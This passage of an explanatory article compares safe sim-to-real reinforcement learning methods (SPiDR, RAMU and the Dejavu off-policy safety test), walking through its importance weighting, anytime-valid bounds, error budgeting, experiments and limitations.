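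The strongest competitor was RAMU, a robust method by James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman. It trains in one simulator and gives extra weight to unfavorable outcomes when estimating future reward and cost. On the first four tasks in the table, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well. On Race Car, where the equations themselves change, only SPiDR met the limit.

RAMU did much worse on the real Go1, where it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This comparison favors SPiDR, because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomization. According to As and colleagues, the two methods could be combined, but they did not test this.

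### Testing a candidate without running it

SPiDR's guarantee applies to a training method, so an engineer with a finished policy still has to decide whether to install it on a particular robot. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test for this decision, called Dejavu. The test requires an *incumbent*, a policy that already runs safely in the real system. A new candidate policy trains in simulation, and Dejavu uses the incumbent's episodes to estimate the candidate's cost in the real system before it acts there.

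The estimate uses importance weighting, which counts an episode more heavily if the candidate is more likely than the incumbent to produce it. Suppose a risky action has a cost of 10 and a safe one has a cost of 1. The incumbent takes the risky action 10% of the time, and the candidate would take it 20% of the time. Each risky episode gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each safe one gets 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. In 100 episodes with 10 risky actions, the weighted average cost is (10 × 2 × 10 + 90 × 0.89 × 1)/100 ≈ 2.8, which matches the candidate's true average cost. The method needs no model of the real system because it only reweights outcomes that occurred there.

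In longer episodes the weights of the separate steps multiply and can become enormous. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 131. Dejavu therefore caps the product at $\rho_{\max}$, which is about 2.7 in the experiments. For an incumbent $\pi$ and a candidate $\tilde\pi$, each episode of $H$ steps contributes

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min\!\Big(\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\ \rho_{\max}\Big)\,c_t.$$

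Tangri and Calliess also train the candidate to stay close to the incumbent, which keeps the weights near 1.

### A bound that is valid at every sample size

The test needs an upper bound on the candidate's average cost. An ordinary 95% bound is reliable only if the researcher fixes the number of episodes in advance. If the researcher instead recalculates the bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good, the chance that it is wrong exceeds 5%. Dejavu's bound remains valid however often the researcher checks it.

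It works like a gambler betting that the true average is below some value $m$. The costs are rescaled to numbers $Y_n$ between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each episode multiplies it by $1+b_n(m-Y_n)$, where $b_n$ is the size of the bet. If the true average is $m$ or higher, the capital can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so reaching $1/\alpha$ is strong evidence that the average is below $m$. For $\alpha=0.05$, the capital must reach 20. If $m=0.5$, the bet is 1 and the observed cost is 0.1 in every episode, the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and passes 20 after nine episodes.

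Real tests take much longer because the costs are rescaled by the largest possible value of $X$. In the experiment with the HalfCheetah robot, that value is about 272 and the cost limit is 5, so $m$ is only 0.018. The settings imply that the first test needs at least 427 episodes of 1,000 steps, even if none incurs any cost.

A company that keeps updating its robots will run many tests, and even a small error rate per test adds up. Dejavu divides a total error budget of 7.5% into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The first share, 3.75%, covers all the candidates tested against the first incumbent. Half of it goes to the first candidate, and the rest is reserved for later ones in case the first fails. If a candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent, and its test's error allowance carries over to the next test. If the very first candidate passes, for example, the second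 test has an allowance of 2.7% instead of 0.8%. If a candidate fails, the next candidate's test can reuse the same episodes. Another 2.5% covers the possibility that the original incumbent was unsafe, so the probability of ever installing an unsafe policy is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, but it has other conditions:

- The cost of a step has a known maximum.
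- The weights never exceed the cap. In particular, the incumbent must sometimes take every action that the candidate would take.
- Nobody uses the current incumbent's real data or test results to train or choose the candidates.
- The first incumbent is safe, or has passed a test on its own episodes.
- Episodes are independent, and the real system and its starting conditions don't change.

### Three experiments with a simulated "real" system

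Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in three environments, with 20 training runs in each. The "real" system was also a simulator, made less favorable than the one used for training.

| Environment | Cost limit | How the "real" system differed | "Real" steps used by Dejavu | Share of weight left after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, lower mass and damping | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
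| Point Goal | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, lower damping, altered mass, a delay of one step | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu kept to its safety guarantee in all three environments and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test called HCPI was also safe, but its policies barely improved. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. SPiDR stayed safe, and its only "real" steps were those needed to tune $\lambda$ separately for each environment, which Tangri and Calliess did not count.

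In every environment, the share in the table's last column is below 1, which means that some weights exceeded the cap and the second condition failed. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. On HalfCheetah, if the 20% loss were the same at every step, the paper's worst-case formula would allow an error of about 20, four times the cost limit. The actual error was probably far smaller, because the formula assumes the maximum cost wherever weight is missing. Still, the proof doesn't strictly cover these runs, so the evidence for their safety is experimental.

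Twenty runs are also too few to confirm the guaranteed error rate. Even if none had ever installed an unsafe policy, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that a run does so would be 14%, above the guaranteed limit of 10%.

### What each method needs from the real system

SPiDR can produce a policy for a machine that has never run, provided that disagreement between the simulators covers their errors. Dejavu needs a safe incumbent policy to start, but it replaces the assumption about simulator error with data from the system where the policy will run. Tangri and Calliess regard the methods as complementary, since SPiDR could train the candidates that Dejavu tests. Both methods limit average cost, so neither rules out rare episodes with a very high cost.

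The data requirement would be hard to meet for insulin dosing. A test that needed 427 episodes, as the first HalfCheetah test does, would take 14 months for one patient if each episode lasted a day, and the patient's body could change in the meantime. Pooling data from many patients would be faster, but the result would apply to their average cost, which could hide harm to a particular group. The incumbent would also have to vary its doses at random with known probabilities, because a standard dosing rule that always gives the same dose in the same situation provides no evidence about any other dose.
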